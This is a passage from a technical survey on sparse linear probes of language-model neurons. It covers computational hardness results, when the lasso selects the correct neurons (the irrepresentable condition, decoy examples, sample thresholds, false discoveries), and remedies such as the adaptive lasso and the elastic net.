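Here $C$ is a constant, $\|\xi\|^2$ is the total squared noise over all $n$ examples, $k$ is the number of relevant neurons, and $\zeta$ is the restricted eigenvalue. The noise need not be random. With unlimited computing time, the error can be as low as $4\|\xi\|^2/n$ for any matrix. Gupte and colleagues ask what would follow if a fast method's error bound had $\zeta^{2-\beta}$ in place of $\zeta^2$. The lasso has $\beta = 0$, and the bound for a method with $\beta = 2$ would not depend on $\zeta$.

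A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $B$. In the lattice problem used here, someone adds or subtracts each of $D$ basis vectors, moves the result slightly, and asks us to recover the signs. A standard method due to Babai solves for the coefficients as real numbers and then rounds them. It works when the displacement is at most about $1/\kappa(B)$ times the length of the shortest nonzero lattice vector. The condition number $\kappa(B)$ is large when the basis vectors are nearly redundant.

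Gupte and colleagues turn this into a regression problem by splitting the $D$ signs into $k$ groups and making one column for every pattern of signs within a group. Extra rows force the probe to use one column from each group with a weight close to 1, so choosing $k$ columns amounts to choosing all $D$ signs. With 48 signs in four groups of 12, each group has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ columns, for a total of 16,384. The other rows are random draws from a Gaussian distribution whose correlations come from $B$.

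A fast regression method with a given $\beta$ would then recover the signs for displacements up to about $1/\kappa(B)^{2-\beta}$, ignoring factors polynomial in $D$. This improves on Babai's method only if $\beta > 1$. The theorem is therefore evidence against large improvements on the lasso, but a method whose error grew like $1/\zeta$ would not contradict it. Gupte and colleagues also cite algorithms that transform the columns before running the lasso and, for some matrices, succeed where the plain lasso fails.

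The lattice result is also a more serious obstacle for probes with a hundred neurons than for probes with four. With 16,384 columns and $k = 4$, the lattice has 48 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds that cryptographers rely on. With $k = 128$, it has 896.

### Random examples with correlated neurons

Both of these results require the method to return a sparse probe. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, let the method use every neuron. The examples are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown correlations, and the method must reach a prediction error of 0.01. With unlimited computing time, about $k\log(d/k)$ examples are enough. The paper gives evidence that fast methods need roughly $k^2$ examples, or roughly $d$ if that is smaller.

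Buhai and colleagues start from the problem of distinguishing data whose columns are all independent from data in which some combination of $k+1$ columns varies unusually little. In the second kind, $k$ of those columns almost determine the remaining one, so a good regression method could be used to distinguish the two kinds by trying to predict that column from the others. Researchers believe that no fast method can distinguish them with far fewer than $k^2$ examples, and Buhai and colleagues prove this for two broad classes of algorithms.

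This is weaker evidence than a proof of NP-hardness. One of the two classes consists of statistical-query algorithms, which use only noisy averages over the data. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, point out that lower bounds for this class sometimes make a problem look harder than it is. In one problem about four-dimensional arrays of side $p$, these algorithms need at least about $p^3$ samples, while a fast method outside the class needs about $p^2$.

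A requirement of $k^2$ examples is easy to meet for a typical sparse probe. The compound-word datasets have 10,000 examples each, which is $k^2$ for a probe with 100 neurons. However, no known fast method works with $k^2$ examples on every such distribution. Without further assumptions, the known fast methods need a number of examples proportional to $d$, and with that many examples an ordinary dense probe also predicts well.

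Testing whether one particular neuron has a non-zero weight is a separate problem, and it can be hard even when the neurons are far from redundant. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression*, construct a fast test for questions of this kind when the correlations between neurons are unknown. They give evidence that improving on it, if statistically possible at all, would be computationally hard once $k$ is well above $\sqrt{n}/\log d$. For $n = 10{,}000$ examples and $d = 16{,}384$ neurons, that threshold is about 10, ignoring constants.

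### When the relevant neurons are a random set

Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, take the opposite approach. They allow practically any matrix, but assume that the $k$ relevant columns are a random set. The weights on those columns can still be as awkward as possible. Their polynomial-time algorithm reaches prediction error $\epsilon$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the possible supports, with

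$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2 k^4\,(\log\log\kappa(X))^2\,\log d}{\epsilon^2\,\delta}\right)$$

examples. Here $\kappa(X)$ measures how large the weights of a $k$-sparse probe can be when its predictions have a mean square of 1. It is large when a few columns can nearly cancel out, but taking the logarithm twice makes it almost irrelevant: even for $\kappa(X) = 2^{64}$, the double logarithm in base 2 is only 6.

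The algorithm combines two easy cases. If a small set of columns is known to contain the relevant ones, ordinary least squares on that set predicts well. If the true weights have a small total absolute size $\|w^*\|_1$, the lasso predicts well from about $\sigma^2\|w^*\|_1^2\log d/\epsilon^2$ examples. Near-redundant columns can make this number very large, because a target that depends on their small differences needs huge weights.

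Suppose each neuron's activation is a shared signal $u$ plus a small part of its own, $x_j = u + 0.01\,z_j$, and the target is $z_2 - z_3$. The probe must then be $100x_2 - 100x_3$, which has a total absolute weight of 200. If we keep $x_1$ and replace every other $x_j$ with $c_j = 100(x_j - x_1)$, the same target becomes $c_2 - c_3$, which has a total absolute weight of 2. The number of examples required by the lasso's guarantee grows with the square of this total, so the change reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

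Chandrasekaran and colleagues find such a change of basis for any matrix:

1. Draw $k-1$ columns at random and check which of the other columns they nearly reproduce.
2. Replace each of those columns with the part that the $k-1$ columns miss, scaled up.
3. Add the $k-1$ columns to a list of columns whose weights will be unrestricted.
4. Repeat until the weights outside the list are small for most supports.
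5. Fit the probe by least squares, limiting the total absolute weight outside the list only.

The search in the first step succeeds because drawing $k$ columns at random is the same as drawing $k-1$ and then one more. If random sets of $k$ columns are often nearly redundant, then some $k-1$ columns must nearly reproduce a substantial share of all the others. Otherwise, the basis needs no change. The double logarithm arises because each phase of the procedure reduces the largest weight that may be needed to its square root, so six phases take it from $2^{64}$ to 2.

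The guarantee describes how the number of examples grows, but it is of little use for probes of realistic size. With $k = 5$, $d = 16{,}384$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 6 million examples, even without the constant and the double logarithm. Ordinary least squares on all the neurons needs only about $d/\epsilon$, or 160,000.

The theorem also guarantees only that the probe predicts well, not that it identifies the relevant neurons. Writing $c_2$ in terms of neurons brings in $x_1$, which may be unrelated to the target, and the fitted probe can use many more than $k$ neurons. Identifying the relevant neurons, called support recovery, requires further conditions, such as the irrepresentable condition for the lasso.

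### Are a network's relevant neurons like a random set?

The theorem needs the relevant neurons to be a random choice given the correlations among all the columns. Training starts from random weights, so it is a matter of chance whether neuron 12 or neuron 9,000 comes to respond to French, but this kind of randomness doesn't meet that condition. Renumbering the neurons moves the columns and the relevant support together, so the relationship between them stays the same.

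This is doubtful because neurons that respond to the same property are active on the same examples, so they tend to be more correlated than randomly chosen neurons are. The three "social security" neurons are an example. Even if $\delta$ were as low as 1%, the guarantee could fail for about 7 billion of the 730 billion triples in a layer, and the triples that interest researchers might well be among them.

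On the other hand, training isn't designed to produce the support that is hardest to find. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that any hard case must combine a matrix with a support chosen adversarially for it. The support in a trained network falls somewhere between random and adversarial, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### How fast could an exact search be?

Trying every set of $k$ neurons out of $d$ takes about $d^k$ fits. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) argued that no algorithm can be much faster in the worst case. The argument relied on conjectures about exactly how fast well-known problems can be solved, and several of those conjectures turned out to be false in late 2026.

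Their main result starts from the problem of finding $k$ points in a network, all joined to each other, with the smallest total edge weight. Each point becomes a column. Each edge of weight $a$ becomes a row with $2\sqrt{a}$ in the columns of its two endpoints, 0 elsewhere, and a target of $\sqrt{a}$. If the probe selects neither endpoint, it predicts 0, and if it selects one with weight 1, it predicts $2\sqrt{a}$; the squared error is $a$ in both cases. If it selects both with weight 1, it predicts $4\sqrt{a}$, and the error is $9a$. The total error is therefore a constant plus eight times the total weight of the edges between selected points, so the best probe selects the points that solve the original problem. Other rows keep the selected weights close to 1 and penalise pairs of points with no edge between them.

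*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the conjecture that finding the lightest group of $k$ points takes about $d^k$ steps. The paper presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that disproves two central hypotheses about running times. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other computing the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. As a result, the lightest group can be found in about $d^{\,k - 0.0017\lfloor k/3\rfloor}$ steps.

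Gupte and Vaikuntanathan also used a lattice problem in which we are given $m$ basis vectors and must find the combination with coefficients 0 or 1 that is closest to a target. They conjectured that this takes about $2^m$ steps, but the new algorithm also solves this problem in fewer than $2^{0.9999m}$ steps. To apply it, we split the coefficients into three equal groups and make a point for each of the $2^{m/3}$ ways to set a group's coefficients. The squared distance to the target is a sum of terms that each involve at most two coefficients, so we can divide it among the edges between points in different groups. The triangle with the smallest total weight then gives the closest combination.

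An earlier lower bound of about $d^{k/2}$, by Har-Peled, Indyk and Mahabadi, assumes the k-SUM hypothesis, which concerns how hard it is to find $k$ numbers that add up to zero. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) disproved the hypothesis for every odd $k$ from 5 upwards. It has not been disproved for even $k$ from 4 upwards.

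| Claimed lower bound on worst-case running time | Conjecture behind it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About $d^k$ for $k \ge 4$ | Lightest group of $k$ points takes $d^k$ steps | Refuted |
| About $d^k$ | Closest 0-or-1 lattice combination takes $2^m$ steps | Refuted |
| About $d^{k/2}$ | k-SUM hypothesis | Refuted for odd $k$, open for even $k \ge 4$ |
| About $d^2$ for $k = 2$ | Orthogonal vectors hypothesis | Unaffected |
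| About $d^k$ for absolute instead of squared error | Strong exponential time hypothesis | Unaffected |

The orthogonal vectors hypothesis is that finding two perpendicular vectors among many lists of 0s and 1s takes roughly as long as checking every pair. The strong exponential time hypothesis is that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that their method affects neither hypothesis. If a slightly stronger version of the second hypothesis is true, the bound for absolute error holds even if the algorithm has unlimited time to study the matrix before it sees the target. This is relevant to researchers who probe the same activations for many properties.

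Refuting a hardness conjecture doesn't make sparse regression any faster. Fischer (2026) makes the same point about geometric problems in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, noting that the reductions from the refuted hypotheses are still correct but are no longer evidence of hardness. The known savings are also tiny. Reducing the exponent by 0.0017 would shorten a search over 16,384 neurons by less than 2%, even ignoring the new algorithm's enormous constants.

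For squared error, the surviving conjectures still allow much faster searches than trying every set. At a million steps per second, a search for the best four neurons that took $d^2$ steps would finish in under five minutes, while trying every set would take 95 years. For eight neurons, even $d^4$ steps would take more than 2,000 years. The results of Zhang, Gupte, Buhai and their colleagues on prediction error rest on other assumptions, so the refutations don't affect them.

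### Measuring a real layer

These theorems don't settle whether a language model's activations are hard to search, because none of them includes measurements of those activations. We could easily find upper bounds on the restricted eigenvalue. Any pair of highly correlated neurons gives one, and a neuron that is inactive on every example makes the eigenvalue zero until we drop its column. Showing that the restricted eigenvalue is large is much harder, because we have to show that no roughly sparse combination of neurons nearly cancels out. Buhai and colleagues note that certifying a closely related property is believed to be computationally difficult.

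The architecture provides conflicting evidence. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the vector $h$ has entries, and before the nonlinearity, each neuron's value is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. The columns of these values must therefore be heavily redundant. The nonlinearity removes the exact redundancy, but how much near-redundancy remains depends on the network and the text.

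The answer also depends on the dataset. In the simplified example of three neurons whose lists of a hundred phrases share only "social security", the three columns are identical if none of the negative examples contains any of the other phrases. The restricted eigenvalue is then zero, and no method could tell that all three neurons are needed. In text where every listed phrase is equally common, only one in a hundred activations of each neuron coincides with activations of the other two, so the columns are nearly perpendicular. A researcher can therefore make these neurons easier to tell apart by choosing more varied negative examples.

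## When does the lasso select the right neurons?

The error bounds in the previous section describe how well the lasso predicts. Whether it also selects the right neurons depends mainly on how strongly the irrelevant neurons correlate with the relevant ones.

For a numerical target, the lasso solves

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. We assume that the target and every column have mean zero, so that the probe needs no constant term, and that each neuron has variance 1 unless stated otherwise.

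### How the penalty sets weights to zero

A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The squared error and the sum of absolute weights are both convex, and so is their total. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill solves the problem. The number of non-zero weights is not convex, because the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each use one neuron, but the point halfway between them, $(0.5, 0.5)$, uses two.

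Many convex penalties never produce exact zeros. A ridge penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2} w_j^2$ has slope $\lambda w_j$, which vanishes as the weight approaches zero, so even a nearly useless neuron gets a small weight. The slope of $\lambda|w_j|$ stays at $\lambda$ all the way down to zero. Moving a weight away from zero therefore costs $\lambda$ per unit, and this is worthwhile only if it reduces the error faster than that. The rate of reduction is the covariance between the neuron and the residual $y - Xw$, the part of the target that the probe has not yet explained. A set of weights is therefore optimal exactly when

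$$\frac{1}{n}x_j^\top (y - Xw) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j) \quad \text{if } w_j \neq 0, \qquad \left|\frac{1}{n}x_j^\top (y - Xw)\right| \le \lambda \quad \text{if } w_j = 0 .$$

In the lasso solution, every selected neuron has a covariance of $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ with the residual, and no other neuron has a covariance larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value. The rest of this section follows from these two conditions.

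If the neurons are uncorrelated, each weight depends only on that neuron's covariance with the target, $c_j = \frac{1}{n}x_j^\top y$:

$$\hat w_j = \mathrm{sign}(c_j)\,\max(|c_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. With covariances of 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights are 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Best-subset selection with $k = 3$ would choose the same three neurons but leave their weights at 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3. The lasso therefore selects the right neurons when they are uncorrelated, although it shrinks their weights, but it can select the wrong ones when neurons are correlated.

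### The path of solutions

Researchers rarely know in advance which $\lambda$ will give the number of neurons they want, so they often compute solutions for a whole range of values, known as the lasso path. When $\lambda$ is larger than every $|c_j|$, all weights are zero. As it falls, the neuron with the largest $|c_j|$ enters first. While the selected set $S$ and the signs $s$ of its weights stay the same, the first optimality condition gives

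$$w_S = C_{SS}^{-1}(c_S - \lambda s),$$

where $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ contains the correlations between neurons and $C_{SS}$ is the block for the selected ones. Each weight then changes along a straight line. The line bends when another neuron's covariance with the residual reaches $\lambda$, so that it joins the set, or when a selected weight reaches zero, so that its neuron leaves.

The path can be extremely long in theory. Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, construct problems with $d$ neurons whose paths have $(3^d + 1)/2$ straight segments. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, that number has more than 7,800 digits. They also show how to compute a short approximate path, and note that on real data the number of segments seems to grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. Li and Singer (2018), in *The Well Tempered Lasso*, explain the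 gap between the worst case and real data by proving that a tiny amount of noise in the data makes the length polynomial. A researcher can also skip the path and solve the problem for a few values of $\lambda$.

### Yes-or-no labels

For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the usual choice is to add the same penalty to the average logistic loss:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i + b)}\big) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j| .$$

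This problem is also convex, and its optimality conditions have the same form. The residual for example $i$ becomes $y_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Examples that the probe classifies correctly with high confidence therefore have little effect on which neuron enters next. The path curves instead of following straight lines.

If half the examples are positive and all weights are zero, every $p_i$ is 1/2, and a neuron's covariance with the residual is a quarter of the difference between its average activations on positive and negative examples. The first neuron that the logistic lasso selects is therefore the top neuron in a mean-difference ranking. The two methods can choose different neurons from the second onwards, because the lasso then scores each neuron by its covariance with the current probe's residual.

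### Scaling the neurons and refitting the weights

Multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 makes the lasso more likely to select it, even though it contains no new information, because a weight one tenth as large now gives the same predictions and gets a tenth of the penalty. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes this dependence on scale. This is the most common normalization, but others can lead the lasso to select different neurons. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compared dividing each feature by its standard deviation with dividing it by its largest absolute value on four real datasets. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under the first method all had a weight of zero under the second.

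Even after standardising, the lasso shrinks the coefficients of rarely active neurons more. Suppose a neuron is uncorrelated with the others, is either on or off, is on for a fraction $q$ of the examples, and raises the target by $\beta$ when it is on. Its standardised covariance with the target is $\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is $0.5\beta$ for a neuron active on half the examples and about $0.1\beta$ for one active on 1% of them. Any $\lambda$ between these values removes the rare neuron and keeps the common one, although both have the same effect when active. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes this difference but makes the estimates noisier. Chance covariances are then about five times as large for the rare neuron as for the common one, so the lasso is more likely to select irrelevant neurons that are rarely active.

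The lasso also shrinks the weights of the neurons it keeps. If a neuron's weight should be 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, soft thresholding gives it 0.6. A common solution is to choose the neurons with the lasso, then fit a new probe on those neurons alone, without the L1 penalty.

Without this second fit, the same $\lambda$ controls both how much the weights shrink and which neurons are selected. A small $\lambda$ helps prediction by limiting the shrinkage, but it also lets in irrelevant neurons. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) cites a proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that the $\lambda$ with the best predictions selects many irrelevant variables. A researcher who tunes $\lambda$ only for accuracy on held-out data should therefore expect the lasso to select too many neurons.

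### A decoy that the lasso selects first

Three neurons are enough to make the lasso fail, even with unlimited data and no noise. Let neurons 1 and 2 be uncorrelated, and let the target be their sum, $y = x_1 + x_2$. A third neuron, the decoy, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them:

$$x_3 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 + 0.53\,z,$$

where $z$ is unrelated to the other two neurons and the factor 0.53 brings the variance to 1. An exhaustive search over pairs would choose neurons 1 and 2, because no other pair fits the target perfectly.

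The covariances with the target are 1 for each relevant neuron and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the decoy, so the decoy enters first, at $\lambda = 1.2$. Its weight is then $1.2 - \lambda$, and the covariance of neuron 1 with the residual is

$$1 - 0.6\,(1.2 - \lambda) = 0.28 + 0.6\lambda .$$

This stays below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.7. There neurons 1 and 2 enter together, and from then on the weights are

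$$w_1 = w_2 = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{0.7}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{\lambda}{1.4}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.07$ the weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. The decoy's weight shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases but never reaches zero, so the lasso never selects the true pair alone. No value of $\lambda$ gives a probe with exactly two neurons.

If the decoy's correlation with each relevant neuron is 0.4 instead, its covariance with the target is only 0.8. Neurons 1 and 2 enter first, at $\lambda = 1$, and the decoy never enters.

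| Penalty $\lambda$ | Neurons selected, correlation 0.6 | Neurons selected, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | None | None |
| 1 to 1.2 | Decoy | None |
| 0.7 to 1 | Decoy | 1 and 2 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 1, 2 and decoy | 1 and 2 |

### The irrepresentable condition

The optimality conditions show what separates the two cases. Suppose that the target depends only on the neurons in $S$, with true weights $w^*_S$ and no noise, and that the lasso selects exactly these neurons with the correct signs $s$. The residual is then $X_S(w^*_S - w_S)$, and the condition for selected neurons becomes

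$$C_{SS}\,(w^*_S - w_S) = \lambda s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w^*_S - w_S = \lambda\, C_{SS}^{-1} s .$$

This is the amount by which the penalty shrinks the weights. An irrelevant neuron $j$ stays out only if its covariance with the residual is at most $\lambda$ in size. That covariance is $C_{jS}(w^*_S - w_S)$, where $C_{jS}$ lists the neuron's correlations with the relevant neurons. Substituting the shrinkage and cancelling $\lambda$ from both sides gives

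$$\left| C_{jS}\, C_{SS}^{-1}\, s \right| \le 1 \quad \text{for every irrelevant neuron } j .$$

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named this the irrepresentable condition. The numbers in $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ are the weights of the best linear prediction of neuron $j$ from the relevant neurons, so the condition limits how much of an irrelevant neuron the relevant ones can "represent". The decoy's weights are both 0.6, and their sum of 1.2 violates the condition. With correlations of 0.4, the sum is 0.8, which satisfies it. Because $\lambda$ has cancelled, changing the penalty can't fix a violation.

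The lasso's selection also depends on the signs of the true weights. If the target were $x_1 - x_2$, the decoy that has a correlation of 0.6 with each true neuron would have a covariance of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the target, and the lasso would select the correct pair for every $\lambda$ below 1. Zhao and Yu ran a similar experiment with 1,000 noisy examples and a decoy that the two true variables predicted with weights of 2/3 each. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the decoy first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, a suitable penalty excluded it.

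Correlation between the relevant neurons also changes the result. If neurons 1 and 2 have correlation $\rho$, the decoy's total becomes $1.2/(1 + \rho)$, which falls below 1 once $\rho$ exceeds 0.2. So relevant neurons that tend to be active together are easier to recover here, and ones that are never active together are harder. In the earlier athlete example, the baseball and soccer neurons are never active on the same name, so their correlation is −1/3. If the 2% of athletes' names without the word "season" are spread evenly over the two sports, the total for the "season" neuron is 1.7, and the lasso selects it first.

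An irrelevant neuron can break the condition even if it is only weakly correlated with each relevant neuron. Suppose the target is the sum of eight uncorrelated neurons. A ninth neuron with a correlation of just 0.13 with each of them breaks the condition, since 8 × 0.13 = 1.04, although the eight neurons together explain only 14% of its variance. In general, the more neurons a property depends on, the weaker the correlations that can cause the lasso to select the wrong ones.

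### What happens with noise

Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is nearly necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right neurons when the examples are noisy. For a fixed set of neurons and a growing number of examples, the probability of selecting the right neurons with the right signs approaches 1 if all the totals stay below 1 by some margin. If any total exceeds 1, the probability stays away from 1 even if we pick the best $\lambda$ for each dataset.

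To see how much the margin matters, they generated 100 datasets with 100 rows and 32 columns, 5 of them relevant, and drew fresh noise 1,000 times for each. The correct selection appeared somewhere on the path almost every time when the largest total was below 0.8, and hardly ever when it was above 1.3.

Zou found a less drastic failure with three relevant variables and one irrelevant one. The lasso path contained the true selection in 55%, then 51%, then 53% of simulations as the data became more plentiful and less noisy. Zhao and Yu's proof explains why the rate is about half. Shrinkage pushes the irrelevant variable's weight in one direction, and half the time the noise pushes it the other way, so the two cancel over a short range of small $\lambda$. With several such variables, the noise would have to cancel all of their weights at the same $\lambda$, which is much less likely. Even when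 the true selection is on the path, nothing distinguishes it from the other selections there.

Zhao and Yu also tested how often the condition holds for random correlation matrices, each computed from as many random examples as it had columns. With one column in eight relevant, the condition held for every matrix with 8 columns, for 69% of those with 64 columns and for 20% of those with 256. With half the columns relevant, it held for 34% of the matrices with 8 columns and for none with 64. Neurons in a trained network don't correlate at random, so these percentages don't carry over to a real layer, but they suggest that the condition is hard to meet unless very few neurons are relevant.

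### How many examples does the lasso need?

If correlation is not a problem, the lasso needs surprisingly few examples. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studied columns of independent Gaussian numbers, and found that for large problems the lasso switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success at about

$$n = 2k\log(d - k) + k + 1$$

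examples. Success here means selecting exactly the relevant neurons with the right signs, and it also requires that the relevant weights are not too small compared with the noise. For $k = 8$ and $d = 16{,}384$, the threshold is about 164 examples. The 10,000 examples in each compound-word dataset of Gurnee and colleagues would be enough for about 490 relevant neurons.

Activations are not Gaussian, and many neurons are inactive on most examples. This alone need not raise the threshold. According to *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008), the threshold stays the same for random matrices with mostly zero entries, even if the non-zero fraction of each row approaches zero as the problem grows.

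Correlation between the columns has a much larger effect. Wainwright's guarantee for correlated Gaussian columns multiplies the main term, $2k\log(d-k)$, by at least $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds for every combination of signs. A decoy with a total of 0.8 leaves a margin of 0.2, so the guarantee requires at least 25 times as many examples, or about 3,900 for eight neurons. If there is no margin, there is no guarantee, however many examples are used. A researcher who has thousands of labelled sentences and is looking for a handful of neurons is therefore more likely to fail because of correlated neurons than for lack of data.

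### False selections without correlated neurons

When a property depends on a sizeable share of the neurons, the lasso selects irrelevant ones even if all the columns are independent. Su, Bogdan and Candès simulated datasets with 1,010 examples and 1,000 independent columns in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015). The target depended on 200 of the columns, each with a weight of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary least squares ranks all 200 relevant columns above the rest in almost every dataset of this kind. On average, the lasso had found only 32 of them when it selected its first irrelevant column. By the time it had found all 200, irrelevant columns made up an average of 15% of its selection.

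Shrinkage is again the cause. Suppose the weights of all $k$ relevant neurons are too small by about $\lambda$. The residual then contains $\lambda$ times the sum of these neurons. An irrelevant, independent neuron will by chance have a covariance with this part of the residual, typically of size about $\lambda\sqrt{k/n}$. The lasso selects the neuron if the covariance exceeds $\lambda$. With $k = 200$ and $n = 1{,}010$, this threshold is only about 2.2 standard deviations, and a few per cent of the irrelevant neurons exceed it. With $k = 8$ and $n = 10{,}000$, it would be 35 standard deviations.

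Su and colleagues prove that when $k$, $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion to one another, no choice of $\lambda$ can make the shares of missed and false selections both arbitrarily small. Larger true weights don't help, because the penalty's shrinkage then leaves a larger residual. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights doesn't shrink the selected ones. They also prove that with this penalty both kinds of error vanish as the true weights grow, provided there are fewer relevant columns than examples. In this setting, replacing the hard problem with the easy one therefore makes selection less accurate. L1-penalised logistic regression has the same weakness.

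This problem mostly disappears for small probes. With 1,000 examples, 1,000 columns and very strong signals, the lasso found all the relevant columns before any irrelevant one when only a few were relevant. In a simulation with 250 examples and 18 relevant columns out of 1,000, by the time the lasso had selected all 18, an average of 13% of the columns it had selected were irrelevant. This doesn't contradict Wainwright's formula, which calls for about 267 examples in this case. False selections are a concern mainly for probes with hundreds of neurons, such as those that Gurnee and colleagues needed for true and false statements.

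### Can a researcher check the conditions?

Checking the irrepresentable condition takes only routine matrix algebra if the relevant neurons and their signs are known, but the relevant neurons are what the researcher is trying to find. A wrong selection can also satisfy the condition, so checking it for the neurons that the lasso selected doesn't show that they are the relevant ones. In the three-neuron example with $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects only the decoy. The other two neurons each have a correlation of 0.6 with the decoy, which is below 1, so the decoy alone satisfies the condition.

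Zhao and Yu give a test that doesn't require knowing the relevant neurons. If no two neurons have a correlation larger than $c/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, for some constant $c$ below 1, the condition holds for every possible set of $k$. For $k = 8$ the limit is just under 0.067. A layer of 16,384 neurons has 134 million pairs, and a single pair above the limit voids the guarantee. With 10,000 examples, the largest correlation would be nearly 0.06 by chance even if the neurons were independent. Real neurons will almost certainly fail this test, but that is little evidence that the condition fails, because the test is far stricter. For example, the decoy with correlations of 0.4 fails the test, since the limit for $k = 2$ is 1/3, but the lasso still selects the right neurons.

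The conditions behind the lasso's prediction guarantees are also hard to check. Dobriban and Fan (2013), in *Regularity Properties for Sparse Regression*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition, and likewise for each of two weaker, related conditions. Their theorem doesn't cover the irrepresentable condition. They also show that if the weakest of the three conditions holds in the population, it very probably holds in a sample of roughly $k^2\log d$ well-behaved examples. But the condition is no easier to verify for the population than for the matrix.

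A good restricted eigenvalue also wouldn't guarantee that the lasso selects the right neurons. The three neurons in the example are far from redundant, since every combination of them whose squared weights add up to 1 has a variance of at least 0.15. The lasso's predictions approach the target as $\lambda$ falls, but its selection is still wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

All of these failures occur because the lasso pulls every weight towards zero equally strongly, regardless of its size. The simplest correction is to fit the lasso with a small $\lambda$ and then discard the smallest weights. In the three-neuron example, keeping the two largest weights gives the correct pair whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.47. This method requires a good estimate of all the weights at once, which nearly redundant neurons can prevent. The researcher also has to choose a threshold or a value of $k$.

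Zou's adaptive lasso does this more gradually. It starts from a first estimate $\tilde w$ of the weights and then solves

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{|\tilde w_j|^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

The penalty is now heavier for neurons with small first estimates than for those with large ones. The problem is still convex, and ordinary lasso software can solve it once the columns are rescaled.

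Suppose the first lasso uses $\lambda = 0.35$ and gives the three neurons weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. With $\gamma = 1$, the second step's penalty is $2\lambda$ per unit of weight for neurons 1 and 2 and $4\lambda$ for the decoy. When only the true pair is in the probe, the decoy's covariance with the residual is $1.2 \times 2\lambda = 2.4\lambda$. This is below $4\lambda$, so the decoy stays out. The second step can therefore correct quite a poor first estimate, but not if the first lasso's $\lambda$ is too large. Above 0.44, the second step still selects the decoy, and above 0.7 it can't select neurons 1 and 2 at all, because their first weights are zero.

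In those of Zou's simulations where the ordinary lasso's paths contained the true selection about half the time, the adaptive lasso with $\gamma = 2$ raised the share to 73%, 97% and 100% as the data improved. Zou proves that for a fixed number of variables and enough examples, the adaptive lasso selects the right variables and estimates their weights as well as if we had known from the start which variables were right. The proof extends to logistic regression. But the guarantee depends on a reliable first estimate, which is hard to obtain when there are more neurons than examples. Zou suggests ridge regression for such cases but doesn't prove that it works. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* cautions that large-sample results of this kind, which hold the true weights fixed while the data grow, can be misleading about how a selection method behaves in practice.

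The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty, which helps with duplicate neurons but not with the decoy. If two neurons are identical, the lasso objective is the same whether the probe uses one, the other or any mixture of them, whereas the ridge term makes equal weights the best choice. This is useful to a researcher who wants to find all the neurons that respond to a property, not just an arbitrary one. With the decoy, the extra penalty shrinks neurons 1 and 2 further, and the decoy's covariance with what they leave unexplained is still 1.2 times theirs, so the elastic net never selects the true pair alone either. It also has a second penalty to tune, and Larsson and Wallin show that no rescaling of the columns can make it treat rare and common on-off neurons equally.

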